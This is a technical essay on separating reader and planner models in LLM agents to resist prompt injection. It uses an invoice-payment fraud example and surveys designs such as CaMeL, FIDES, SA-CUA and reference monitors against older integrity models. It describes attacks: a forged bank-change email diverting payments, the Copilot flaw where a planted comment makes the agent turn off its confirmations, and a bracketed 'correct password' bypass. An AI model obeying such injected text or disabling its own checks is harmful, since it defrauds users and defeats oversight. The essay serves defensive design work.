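The table assigns every change in the records to ordinary code. A designer might prefer to let the reader do the work of the intake routine, so that its answer, "Northgate, €4,200", goes straight into the accounts. Clark and Wilson's rules would allow this if the reader were a TP, but three premises together rule it out:

1. A TP that takes a UDI must give a valid result or a rejection for every possible value.
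2. The reader takes emails, which are UDIs.
3. Nobody has certified that a language model gives a valid result or a rejection for every possible email.

The reader is therefore not a TP, and whatever it writes remains a UDI. Another procedure that people can certify has to check the amount before it enters the accounts. The rules do not exclude language models as such. The third premise reflects current knowledge, and a method for certifying models would make it false.

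The planner does not qualify either. Although it sees only trusted text, C2 still requires someone to certify that it turns valid data into valid data. Clark and Wilson classed even what an employee types at a keyboard as a UDI. A payment call from the planner has the same status as a user's request, so the payment routine has to check it. A routine that satisfies C5 would compare the amount with the order and reject the mistaken payment of €42,000, which Biba's rules allowed.

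Human clerks also make mistakes and fall for fraudulent emails, and nobody has certified them for every possible input. This is a good reason to let a model do a clerk's job under a clerk's restrictions, but it doesn't justify letting the model replace the payment routine, because Clark and Wilson treat a clerk as a user rather than a TP. A user can run only the procedures on the list, and those procedures check what the user types. Models also share their weaknesses more widely than clerks do. An email that fools one firm's agent may well work on every other firm that uses the same model, whereas the next clerk may not fall for an email that fooled the first.

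Constrained decoding does not meet C5, because it guarantees only the format of the reader's output. At each step, the program that runs the model excludes any token that would break a required format, so the reader can return only, say, a supplier from the firm's list and an amount with two decimal places. This guarantee holds for every possible email, and a reviewer can confirm it by examining ordinary code. But €4,200.00 and €9,999.00 have the same format, and so do Northgate's account number and the attacker's. European account numbers include check digits to catch typing errors, but the attacker's account is real, so its check digits are correct.

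Besides requiring a correct format, IBM's system checked that an account number already existed, showed the user the customer's name and address for confirmation, and asked for final approval of the whole transaction before changing anything. Constrained decoding is enough for C5 only where every value the format allows would be acceptable. For example, if the reader only files messages under "invoice", "query" or "other", and misfiling does no harm, restricting the model to those labels makes the result safe even when it chooses the wrong one.

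Statistical certification is harder to dismiss. C5 covers every possible value, but firms test most commercial software without proving it correct. In their comments for the workshop, Clark and Wilson said they had meant "certification" to include a broad range of techniques. The assurance group held that assurance is always a matter of degree, and gave the example of an airliner, whose structure must fail so rarely that "never" is a good approximation. On this view, a firm could certify a model that misreads one email in a million.

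If a model passes all of n randomly chosen tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, so showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tests. Each new version of the model would need new tests. More testing would not solve the main problem, however, because the bound applies only to emails drawn from the same source as the tests. The weather an airliner meets does not depend on what its engineers tested, but an attacker can search for emails that the tests missed. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested by adapting their attacks in this way.

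Attackers find bugs in ordinary code too, so the difference between a model and a payment routine is one of degree, but it is large. A short routine that compares two account numbers has few paths through it, and a reviewer can examine them all.

Statistical evidence is more useful where the attacker has no influence on the input, as with a planner that sees only the clerk's requests. It can also help a firm decide how much risk to accept. The assurance group ended its report by asking how to estimate the insurance premium for a system that protects assets of known value. A firm that limits its agent to payments of €50 might reasonably accept the reader's error rate and bear the occasional loss. The firm would then rely on the limit, which ordinary code can enforce, and the reader's output would still be a UDI.

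### Two copies of one model

Businesses developed separation of duty for uncertified people, so it offers another way to use uncertified models. Suppose the firm adds a second copy of its model as a checker. Both copies read the notice about Northgate's new bank, and the firm updates the account only if both accept the notice.

Clark and Wilson called this arrangement, in which different people each perform the same operation, the most primitive form of separation. They preferred to divide a task into parts and assign the parts to people with conflicting motives. They also warned that a computer cannot easily tell whether two registered users are the same person. If the firm registers its two copies as "payer" and "checker", the list of triples contains two users, but the same weights produce both decisions.

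The benefit of a second copy depends on how much the danger varies from one email to another. Let p(x) be the probability that one copy accepts a fraudulent email x, and suppose that the copies sample their answers independently. Both then accept x with probability p(x)². Averaged over all fraudulent emails, this is:

E[p(x)²] = (E[p(x)])² + Var(p(x))

Suppose a single copy accepts one fraudulent email in a thousand on average. If every email had the same chance of success, both copies would accept one in a million. If instead one email in a thousand always succeeds and the rest always fail, both copies accept one in a thousand, so the second copy adds no protection. An attacker who can test emails beforehand will send the kind that always succeeds.

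Using a different model as the checker should help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of many models. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for those similarities. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

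These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, and the questions contained no attacks. In a payment fraud, the attacker supplies the wrong answer, so two fooled models would almost certainly name the same account. The firm needs to know how often one email fools both. Kim and colleagues did not measure that, but in one of their experiments a model judged other models' answers against its own, which is closer to the checker's job. The judge accepted wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer.

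Giving the second copy a different prompt may not help much either. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single model still wrote similar code when the prompts and sampling settings were changed.

Models have no obvious equivalent of an employee's conflicting motives, but a designer can give them different evidence. In Clark and Wilson's purchase, the person who records the delivery looks at the boxes, not the invoice. Another of the workshop's groups similarly thought that two people who reach a result by different processes provide stronger separation than two who repeat the same one. For Northgate's bank details, the second party could call Northgate on a number the firm already has. The attacker's email cannot fool a checker that never reads it, even if the checker is a copy of the same model.

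### Could labels do the same job?

Clark and Wilson claimed that a lattice could not express their rules. A lattice is a set of labels ordered by dominance, like Biba's integrity levels, in which any two labels have a lowest label above both and a highest label below both. In 1982, Steven Lipner had proposed combining the military's secrecy labels with integrity levels and categories in commercial systems. In such schemes, labels determine which data a user may read or write. Clark and Wilson instead tied each piece of data to the programs that may change it, and gave users permission to run particular programs on particular data. A firm whose agent already labels its data may also need a list of these user, program and data triples, depending on whether Clark and Wilson's claim is right.

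Theodore Lee of Trusted Information Systems replied in a paper that Katzke and Ruthberg reprint. Lee replaced ranks with categories, which are unordered names for kinds of data and for staff roles, and gave each program two sets of them. The set a-max contains the categories that the program may write, and v-min contains those that its input must carry. A program S may then:

- write an object O only if label(O) ⊆ a-max(S);
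- read O only if v-min(S) ⊆ label(O) or a-max(S) ⊆ label(O).

In an ordinary program the two sets are equal, so the program cannot turn one kind of data into another. A payment routine with v-min = {invoice clerk} and a-max = {ledger} can accept a clerk's request and write to the ledger. The clerk's label does not contain "ledger", so the clerk can change the ledger only through the routine. This restriction achieves much of what E1 and E2 require.

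The scheme becomes awkward when the routine also has to read the order, the delivery note and the bank record, which carry other categories. Lee acknowledged that v-min can admit one kind of data or every kind, but not a selection of kinds. Lee suggested either letting v-min hold several alternative sets, which would add complexity and overhead, or creating an intermediary program for each kind of data.

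William Shockley of Gemini Computers, which had a secure operating system to promote, took the idea further in a paper for the *11th National Computer Security Conference* (1988). He gave every type of data and every procedure its own categories, and described how to translate any Clark–Wilson policy into labels. In some cases, the labels still granted too much access. Suppose a firm keeps personnel records for four divisions, A to D, and has one procedure for viewing salaries and another for viewing training. An employee should see salaries only in A, but training in all four. The employee's label must include both procedures and all four sets of records, so the employee can also look up salaries in B.

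Shockley therefore added a separate table of triples, agreed with Clark and Wilson that it was "a practical necessity", and criticised Lee for handling the triples inadequately. In doing so, Shockley conceded a large part of Clark and Wilson's case. Labels can express much of the policy, but permission to run a certain procedure on certain data still needs its own list. Shockley's translation also leaves C1, C3 and C5 to human certifiers, so it does not help a language model qualify as a TP.

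The workshop's group on granularity had accepted that Lee could force the rules into Biba's framework, but did not find this particularly useful or enlightening. A follow-up workshop in January 1989 found no fully satisfactory model of integrity and called for work on implementing the triples (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989, *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity*). In a paper there, Ravi Sandhu suggested treating labels as a special case of controls that depend on the properties of a user or of data. Another such property is the data's type, which determines the operations that anyone can perform on it. On that view, an agent can use labels to keep the email out of the planner's context and triples to limit what the planner can do.

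Neither labels nor a fixed list of triples can express some rules about duties. A firm may require one signature on small cheques and two on large ones, so the separation depends on the amount. It may also allow two employees to both prepare and approve payments, provided that neither approves a payment they prepared. Both employees hold both permissions, so the system has to record who prepared each payment. Clark and Wilson expected this to be difficult, because someone would have to list for the system which steps belong together. If that list was faulty, they wanted the system to refuse the action by default. The invoice agent would need the same kind of record if the firm let its planner both propose new suppliers and pay existing ones.

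## Designs that separate the reader from the planner

Since 2023, researchers have designed several agents that partly follow Biba's strict policy and Clark and Wilson's rules for outside input. These agents differ in when the planner decides what to do and in what the glue code records about the values it carries.

### Variables in place of text

Willison (2023) proposed the basic version in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The "privileged" model is the planner, the "quarantined" model is the reader, and the "controller", which is regular software, is the glue code. The glue code stores the reader's output under a name such as VAR1 and gives the planner only the name. The planner can use that name in a tool call, and the glue code swaps in the stored text when it runs the call.

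The Northgate payment could go like this:

| Step | The planner sees | The reader sees | The glue code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk's request to pay this week's invoices | Nothing | Passes on the request |
| 2 | The unpaid order for 300 boxes and Northgate's usual account | Nothing | Looks these up in the firm's records |
| 3 | The name VAR1 | Nothing | Fetches both emails and stores them as VAR1 |
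| 4 | The name VAR2 | Both emails, and the question "What total does Northgate bill?" | Stores the reader's answer, €4,200, as VAR2 |
| 5 | A notice that the payment went through | Nothing | Replaces VAR2 with €4,200 and pays the usual account |

If the attacker's email takes over the reader in step 4, VAR2 might contain the wrong amount or a long argument for using the new account. But the planner receives only the variable's name and already has the account from the firm's records, so the attacker can't add a tool call or change the payee. The glue code would still pay whatever amount VAR2 contained unless it compared that amount with the order. The design also gives the planner slightly more information than Biba would permit, namely that the reader has finished.

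Willison allowed one exception to the rule against showing the planner the reader's answers. If the reader only sorts emails into fixed categories, such as "invoice" and "other", the glue code can confirm that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner.

The payment above is safe from diversion only because the planner chose to look up the account. If it had asked the reader which account to pay, VAR2 could have held the attacker's account number, and the glue code would have sent the money there without the planner seeing the email. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw using the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document and whose meeting notes contain Bob's address. An attacker who can edit the notes can change the address without changing the plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepted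 the criticism and welcomed the researchers' replacement, CaMeL.

Willison called the 2023 design "pretty bad" at the time. It makes an agent harder to build, and a single bug that passes the reader's text to the planner undoes the protection. The reader's text can also mislead the user, because the glue code may display it. If the clerk asks for a summary of the inbox, the summary may include a claim that Northgate has changed banks, and the clerk may then update the record by hand.

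### Fixed plans and separate readers

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) catalogues six designs, including Willison's. All six make an agent less general so that untrusted input has less influence over its actions, but not all of them separate reading from acting.

Plan-then-execute is the pattern most easily mistaken for separation. The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the surrounding program refuses any call that isn't on the list, so an email can't add an action. But the model then reads the emails in the same context and fills in whatever the plan left open. If the plan for Northgate is "read the inbox, look up the order, make one payment", the model chooses which account to pay after both account numbers have entered its context, so the attacker can get the €4,200 even if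 the model follows the plan.

A plan that names the account in advance would prevent this. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss, and the plan fixes the boss's address but leaves the body of the message open. An injection in the calendar can change the message but not its recipient. A list of permitted tools may achieve little. In another of their examples, a file assistant commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them, but an injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

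Unlike Willison's basic design, the map-reduce pattern also separates the readers from each other. In step 4 of the Northgate table, one reader saw both emails, so the attacker's email could have changed the total that the reader took from the genuine invoice. With map-reduce, each email gets its own reader, which might return only whether the email is an invoice. A second step combines the answers, either without a model or with one that receives only outputs in a strictly checked format, such as a number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to an agent that collects the month's invoices for an accounting department. An attacker can still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

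In the action-selector pattern, the model turns the clerk's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. "Pay this week's invoices" would start an ordinary program that does the rest. No email can influence this agent's model, but ordinary code would have to be able to parse the suppliers' invoices. The model is almost exactly like a user in Clark and Wilson's scheme, who can only start certified procedures.

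Context minimisation deals with a different danger, text that the user has pasted into the request. The agent converts the request into, say, a database query, then deletes the request from its context before writing a reply. If the clerk had pasted in the attacker's email, the email could still affect the query but not the reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data. The assistant would then lose little by planning ahead, as long as the plan is flexible enough. The clerk's request needs some flexibility because nobody knows beforehand how many invoices have arrived. In the sixth pattern, code-then-execute, the planner writes a computer program, which can express "for each unpaid order, do the following".

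### CaMeL: the planner writes a program

CaMeL is the main example of code-then-execute. Its planner sees the clerk's request and a description of the tools, and writes the whole program before any tool runs. For the invoices, the program might look like this:

```
emails = read_inbox(since="Monday")
for order in delivered_unpaid_orders():
    bill = ask_reader("Find the bill for this order", order.number, emails)
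    if bill.found:
        make_payment(to=order.supplier_account, amount=bill.total)
```

A custom interpreter then runs the program line by line and calls the tools itself. The reader receives the order number, the emails and the question. The planner receives none of the values, not even the order from the firm's own records. The program must use a restricted form of Python. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the program cannot define its own functions, which helps the interpreter track where every value came from.

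Each value carries two tags. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the value's sources (where it came from) and its readers (the people who may see it). The interpreter tracks which values the program derived from which others. In the Northgate program, the total therefore has the inbox among its sources, while the account comes only from the firm's records. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities. Narisetty and colleagues explain that the term has an older meaning in operating systems, where a capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and gives its holder rights over it.

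Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that takes the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". The firm could write a policy that denies any payment whose destination has a source other than the firm's records. This fixes the flaw in Willison's design. If the planner mistakenly writes a program that gets the account number from the reader, the tag shows that the number came from the inbox, and the interpreter blocks the payment or requires the clerk to approve it. A similar policy could use the readers tag to protect secrets, for example by blocking an email that would send Northgate's prices to a competitor.

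The program also limits what a successful injection can do. Untrusted data can affect which of the planned branches the agent takes but can't add a new one, a property that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. In the program above, the attacker might convince the reader that a bill has arrived when it hasn't. The firm would then pay Northgate early for boxes it has received, which wouldn't benefit the attacker.

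CaMeL's interpreter also tracks conditions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that sends an email only if a bank balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL blocks the email even though its text doesn't include the balance, because sending it would reveal that the balance exceeds the threshold. Garby and colleagues also found ways around this tracking. Northgate's payment depends on an untrusted answer to "has a bill arrived?", so the firm's policy has to let an email determine whether a planned payment happens, but not where the money goes.

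CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so an agent might do most of a long job before a policy stops it. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the program before it runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and transitions, then uses a model checker, a tool that searches all the possible paths for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner receives a description of the path and rewrites the program. One of the rules that Nikolaou and colleagues give as an example forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data:

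always (call send_money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted))

The Northgate program breaks this rule because its total comes from an email. The planner could fix this by replacing `bill.total` with `order.total`, which comes from the firm's records. The reader would then determine only whether a bill exists, and the attacker would have no influence on the amount or the account. For an agent that pays for standard orders, this seems better than taking the amount from the bill and checking it afterwards, although the agent would pay the wrong sum if Northgate had agreed to a discount since the order.

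Someone at the firm still has to write these policies and keep them up to date, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can. As an incidental benefit, the split lets the firm keep its email from the company that supplies the planner. Extracting a total is easier than writing a program, so the reader can be a small model on the firm's own computer.

### FIDES: the planner decides after each result

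CaMeL's planner commits to a program before it receives any results, which is awkward when the next step depends on them. Microsoft's FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner makes a call, receives the result and chooses the next call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES does this without exposing the planner to everything the tools return.

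FIDES gives every message, tool call, argument and result an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read the item. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result takes the less trusted of their integrity labels, as under Biba's low-water mark. Only people allowed to read both pieces may read the result.

When a tool returns a result, the glue code checks whether adding it would lower the integrity of the planner's context. If so, it stores the result as a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If not, the planner sees the result itself. The glue code can do this separately for each field of an email, hiding the subject and body but showing a timestamp that the firm's own server added.

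The planner has two ways to find out more about a hidden variable. It can call `inspect`, which puts the content into its own context and lowers the context's label accordingly. Or it can call `query_llm`, which sends the variable to the reader with a question and a required output type, and stores the answer in a new variable. With Northgate, the agent might proceed as follows:

1. The planner looks up unpaid orders. The records are trusted, so it sees the 300 boxes, the price and the account.
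2. It calls the inbox tool and sees two emails with variable names in place of their text.
3. For each email, it asks the reader whether the text is a bill for this order, and requires a yes or a no. The reader sees that one email and the question.
4. The planner inspects the answers. It sees "yes" for Northgate's invoice and, if the reader works properly, "no" for the attacker's notice.
5. It asks the reader for the total on the invoice. The answer, €4,200, stays in a variable.
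6. It calls the payment tool with the account from step 1 and the variable from step 5. The glue code fills in the amount, checks the labels against the policy and makes the payment.

If the attacker gets a "yes" in step 4, the planner may try to pay Northgate twice, and the payment routine has to catch the duplicate. The inspected answers are untrusted too, so under a strict policy the planner could no longer pay. Costa and colleagues avoid this by including the data type in the label. Types are ranked by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no answer, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can treat a yes or no as harmless while refusing free text from the same email.

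For a consequential action with arguments a₁ to aₙ, the basic policy is:

ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = trusted

Here ℓ is an integrity label and ⊔ gives the less trusted of two labels, so a single untrusted part blocks the action. This rule would block the Northgate payment because the total came from an email. The firm can instead require only the call and the account to be trusted, and leave the amount to the payment routine. FIDES would still refuse a payment to an account number from the attacker's email.

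When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, it stopped every injection only with its policy checks on. With the checks off, 21 injections succeeded, because the planner sometimes inspected a hidden variable and then carried on as usual. An ordinary agent fell for 152. A simpler agent that could never inspect its variables also stopped every attack, even without policy checks, but it could do less. These results don't show whether yes-or-no answers are safe to reveal, because Costa and colleagues tested a version without typed answers. Narisetty and colleagues say that researchers have evaluated FIDES, CaMeL and similar systems mostly with fixed attacks, not adaptive ones.

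Microsoft has since added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. As of June 2026, Microsoft's documentation described the feature as experimental and available only in Python, with a .NET version "coming soon". By default, it hides untrusted tool results from the planner. If a developer turns this off, the planner reads the emails directly and loses access to any tool that does not allow untrusted contexts. This is also a low-water-mark policy, and it would cause the same trouble for an invoice agent. Each tool's documented setting also applies to the whole context, whereas the research design can set separate rules for the account and the amount.

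Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES treats data with a forgotten label as trusted. Microsoft's documentation gives that default for content in general but says that unlabelled tool output counts as untrusted. Elsewhere it says that a tool with no declared label passes on the combined label of its inputs. If the planner called an unlabelled inbox tool with trusted inputs, that rule would mark the attacker's email as trusted. A firm should therefore label its inbox tool explicitly.

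Garby and colleagues object that both CaMeL and FIDES build the split into the system's architecture. They propose a small programming language, LLMbda, in which a program can create a reader whenever it needs one: it copies a conversation, clears it, asks a model about an email and discards the copy. Every value carries a label, and a program can raise an untrusted value to trusted only through an explicit command that a reviewer can find. They proved, with a proof checker, that labelled data can't influence anything it shouldn't, even when the model writes and runs new code. CaMeL has no comparable proof. Costa and colleagues proved a narrower property for FIDES. It covers secrets copied into a tool call but not what an observer might infer from the agent's choice of calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

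### When the email is on a screen

The designs above assume that tools return data in separate pieces, which glue code can label. Some agents instead look at screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. A single screenshot of the clerk's mail program contains the program's own buttons, Northgate's invoice and the attacker's notice. Clicks are also ambiguous, because the same click might open a menu or press a "confirm new bank details" button that the attacker put in the email.

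Seip and colleagues' SA-CUA masks the whole screen, then uncovers only the regions it has reason to trust. A region is untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. In a mail program, for example, the label "From" is trusted, but the sender's name next to it is not. An earlier system left the screen visible and masked only the untrusted regions, so any it missed reached the planner.

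SA-CUA decides what to uncover with rules based on the accessibility tree, a description of the screen's elements also used by software such as screen readers for blind users. A language model proposes the rules in advance for each application or type of web page. The model receives the tree's structure with every piece of text replaced by its length, so the wording of an email can't persuade it to trust the email. A further check uses the real text but can only delete rules. When the agent runs, ordinary code applies the rules to each screenshot.

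For the Northgate invoice, the planner would see the mail program's toolbar, with blank areas where the messages are. It asks the reader, which sees the full screen, for the total and receives a variable that hides the answer. The planner may scroll anywhere but may click and type only in trusted regions, so it can't press the attacker's button. The sender wrote the text of Northgate's message in the inbox, so SA-CUA has to verify that element against an independent source before the planner can click on it. SA-CUA also has to verify the total this way before the planner can type it into a payment form.

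Seip and colleagues tested the masking on 160 hand-labelled screens from 18 websites and 13 applications. Of 6,467 untrusted elements that could contain free text, SA-CUA left none visible, whereas the earlier system left between 37% and 44% of them visible on the web pages. SA-CUA also masked between 62% and 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model proposed the rules. The result for untrusted elements is encouraging, but elements on the same page resemble each other, so it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar sites than the large number of elements suggests.

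SA-CUA also makes an exception that violates the Biba model. It uncovers untrusted elements that match certain short patterns, such as prices, dates and reference numbers, on the grounds that they are too short to contain an instruction. Even with perfect rules, this would have shown the planner 59% of the short untrusted values in the test. The planner might therefore see a price that the attacker wrote. If a single bit can steer a planner, as Seip and colleagues warn, a price can too. Verifying a value before the planner uses it in a payment reduces the danger, but the planner could still choose a different next step because of what it saw.

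### How the designs map onto the older rules

The last column below gives the closest rule for each design. None of the matches is exact.

| Design | Subjects | Labels | Who holds the tools | Nearest older rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | One model that never sees results | None | Ordinary code, which runs the action the model picks | Clark–Wilson E2: users run only listed procedures |
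| Plan-then-execute | One context that plans and then reads | None | That same context, within its plan | Biba's ring policy, plus a fixed list of calls |
| Map-reduce | One reader per document and a step that combines their answers | None, but code checks the format of each answer | The combining step | Biba's strict integrity between documents |
| Willison's dual-model pattern | Planner and reader | None on individual values; the planner sees only names for untrusted text | Glue code, at the planner's request | Biba's strict integrity, with the glue code exempt |
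| CaMeL | Planner, reader and interpreter | Sources and permitted readers on every value | The interpreter, which follows the planner's program | Biba's strict integrity for the planner and low-water mark for values |
| FIDES | Planner and reader | Integrity, confidentiality and optionally type, on messages, calls and values | Glue code, after a policy check | Biba's strict integrity until the planner inspects a variable, then the low-water mark |
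| SA-CUA | Planner, reader and the model that proposes masking rules | Trusted or untrusted, on screen regions and values | The planner, which can click and type only in trusted regions | Biba's strict integrity with an exception for short values, and Clark–Wilson C5 for verified ones |

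## What deterministic code between the contexts can enforce

Separate contexts keep the attacker's email away from the planner, but the code between them still determines whether €4,200 leaves the firm's account. Security engineers call code in that position a reference monitor, a component that checks every use of a protected resource against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues trace it to a 1972 study for the US Air Force by James Anderson. A reference monitor must always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. Narisetty and colleagues consider every credible defence that works by checking an agent's tool calls to be a reference monitor.

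### Three requirements for glue code

Glue code is invoked for every payment only if the agent has no other route to the bank. An agent that also controls a web browser logged in to the bank's site can make a transfer there without running the payment routine. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) adds that the monitor must control reading as well as acting, so that an email enters a model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read. The monitor also has to decide one request at a time. If the agent sends two payment calls in parallel, the program must put them in some order before checking them.

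A flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) allowed an agent to tamper with its own monitor. Copilot's agent mode asked the user before it ran a terminal command, but it wrote files in the project folder without asking. One of those files held the settings, including one that turned off every confirmation. An attacker could plant a comment in a source file that told the agent to change that setting and then run a command. In Dongol's model of this attack, withdrawing the agent's permission to run commands did not stop the attack, because the agent could still write the setting that restored the permission. The agent must also lose access to the settings before it reads anything untrusted, or never have that access. Since version 1.104, VS Code's agent has asked the user before it edits those settings files.

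The size requirement rules out a language model as the monitor, since nobody can verify one. Some designs still rely on a model indirectly. Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a policy, but a language model writes that policy and widens it as the task goes on. The check is short and deterministic, but the protection it provides depends on the quality of the policy.

### What label tracking can guarantee

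Some glue code also passes labels from value to value while the agent runs, as FIDES does. Costa and colleagues found that this method can, in general, enforce a combination of safety properties and a condition called explicit secrecy.

A safety property rules out a bad event, such as paying for one order twice. Any violation happens at a particular step, so code that checks each step against a record of the earlier ones can block it. The requirement that the firm eventually pay every valid invoice is not a safety property, because the agent could always pay a waiting invoice later. No particular step violates this requirement, so the code can't enforce it by blocking one.

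Explicit secrecy concerns the data that tool calls move around. Let d₁ and d₂ be two states of the stored data that agree on everything public, written d₁ =ₗ d₂, and let g be the combined effect of the tool calls in one run. Explicit secrecy requires, for every sequence of calls the agent can make:

d₁ =ₗ d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

The calls therefore never copy a secret into a public place. Replacing "public" with "trusted" gives a condition on integrity. If two inboxes differ only in the attacker's email, a given sequence of calls has the same effect on the firm's trusted records in both.

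The condition doesn't restrict which sequence the agent follows, so the email may still determine whether a payment happens. It also doesn't cover the timing and size of messages, and the proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger condition, noninterference, which also covers the choice of calls. They rejected it because it would essentially forbid any call with public effects once the agent had called a tool that may read secrets. The integrity equivalent would forbid every payment after the agent opens the inbox, as the low-water mark does.

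### Seven checks on one payment

The following program combines seven properties that ordinary code can enforce for the invoice agent:

```
allowed = permissions.tools_for("planner")   # no tool can edit this list
program = planner(request, allowed)          # the inbox is still closed
freeze(program, allowed)

def pay(order_no, billed):                   # the frozen program calls this
    with lock(order_no):
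        order   = records.order(order_no)
        account = records.supplier(order.supplier).account
        amount  = records.boxes_received(order_no) * order.price
        payment = (order_no, account, amount)

        require "pay" in allowed
        require not ledger.has_paid(order_no)
        require billed == amount             # 4200 == 300 * 14
        require approvals.use_once(payment, not_by=request.user)

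        log.append(payment, billed, request)
        ledger.add(payment)
        bank.transfer(account, amount)
```

**No untrusted text enters the planner's context.** The glue code builds the planner's input from only the clerk's request and the tool list, and calls the planner before opening the inbox. The code selects text by source, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. If the planner needs information about later results, the code can send a fixed message such as "payment refused" and omit the text that caused the refusal.

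As in CaMeL, the code fixes the program's tool calls before the agent first reads untrusted data. After `freeze`, an email cannot add a call to the program, such as "change bank account" or a second transfer.

**The routine takes the account number from the supplier's record.** It has no parameter for an account number, so neither the planner nor the reader can supply one. If a model judged whether the account on an invoice matched the record, it could be tricked. Dongol gives an example from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect an account with a prompt that tells a model to grant access to anyone who enters a secret code. The words "correct password", typed in square brackets, opened 43 accounts that had 36 different codes between them. Dongol selected those 43, so they don't show how common the weakness is. When Dongol replayed the recorded answers with an ordinary comparison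 in place of the model's judgement, the right codes still worked, but the bracketed words no longer opened the accounts.

**The payment amount equals the number of boxes received times the agreed price.** For Northgate this is 300 × €14 = €4,200. The routine uses the total on the bill only to check it against this amount. If the attacker makes the reader return €9,999, the check fails and the routine holds the payment for the clerk, so the attacker can delay a payment but not increase it. The same check catches honest mistakes. If only 280 boxes had arrived, the routine would compute €3,920 and reject the bill for €4,200.

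**A second person approves the payment.** The code checks that the approver isn't the clerk who made the request, and ties the approval to one order, one account and one amount. If the approver could only approve "the next payment", an injected payment could use up the approval first. Dongol proved that a small agent whose user approves each use of a message tool has this weakness. The injection sends private data with the user's approval, and the monitor then blocks the message the user wanted to send. A limit of one call per run can fail the same way. Approving the exact call prevents the leak, although an attacker who can measure when the agent sends messages may still learn something.

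**The log only grows.** The code writes each log entry before it contacts the bank, and the agent has no tool that deletes entries. The ledger entry also comes before the transfer, so if the program crashes between the two, Northgate goes unpaid until the nightly comparison with the bank statement. A missed payment is easier to correct than a double payment.

**The agent cannot edit its permissions.** The list of allowed tools, the list of approvers and the code for `pay` must all be stored where none of the agent's tools can write. Copilot's settings were in a file that its agent could edit.

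*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) generalises several of these checks. A correctly formatted payment call may still be unauthorised, so the code gathers the whole call into one record and checks it for three kinds of authority. Each protected field, such as the account, must come from a source allowed to set it. A payload that the receiving system will interpret, such as a database command, must be authorised for its exact effect. The call itself also needs permission, which a ledger cancels after use so that a retry cannot rely on it. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, the system completed 231 tasks safely and let through no call that lacked one or more of these kinds of authority.

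### What the checks take on trust

The payment routine compares records with other records but cannot check whether they are true. If the warehouse recorded 300 boxes when 280 arrived, the routine pays for 300. If someone was fooled last year into storing the attacker's account as Northgate's, every payment since then has passed all seven checks.

The labels may also be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues call the assignment of labels the trusted base of the whole approach, and found it under-specified in every system they surveyed. In a real system, somebody has to decide which email headers, document spans and other agents to trust. Dongol gives the example of a calendar, which seems to belong to the user but is not a trusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders. The firm's price list could have the same problem. If suppliers can update their prices through a web portal,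 then `order.price` is untrusted content in a trusted table, and a supplier can raise the price there to match an inflated bill.

The code also cannot establish that a permitted action serves the user. The firm may have wanted to keep its money until the invoice was due, or to dispute the quality of the paper. Narisetty and colleagues also point out that checking actions does not prevent harmful text, such as a misleading summary.

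### Proofs about agents that obey injections

Dongol also used Isabelle/HOL to prove how far one kind of monitor protects an agent against leaks. The method again compares the agent with a reference agent that never obeys untrusted content. An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent could also leak anything that it leaks, perhaps in response to a different email.

The main result, a fence theorem, has the same condition as Dongol's result on relative integrity: the agent loses every tool that an injection could call by its first untrusted read, and never gets those tools back. It is then relatively secure, whatever its plan is. The proof calls an agent tainted once its context contains untrusted text, and says that the monitor is in deny mode once it has revoked the tools. It then shows that one condition holds throughout the run:

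agent tainted ⇒ monitor in deny mode

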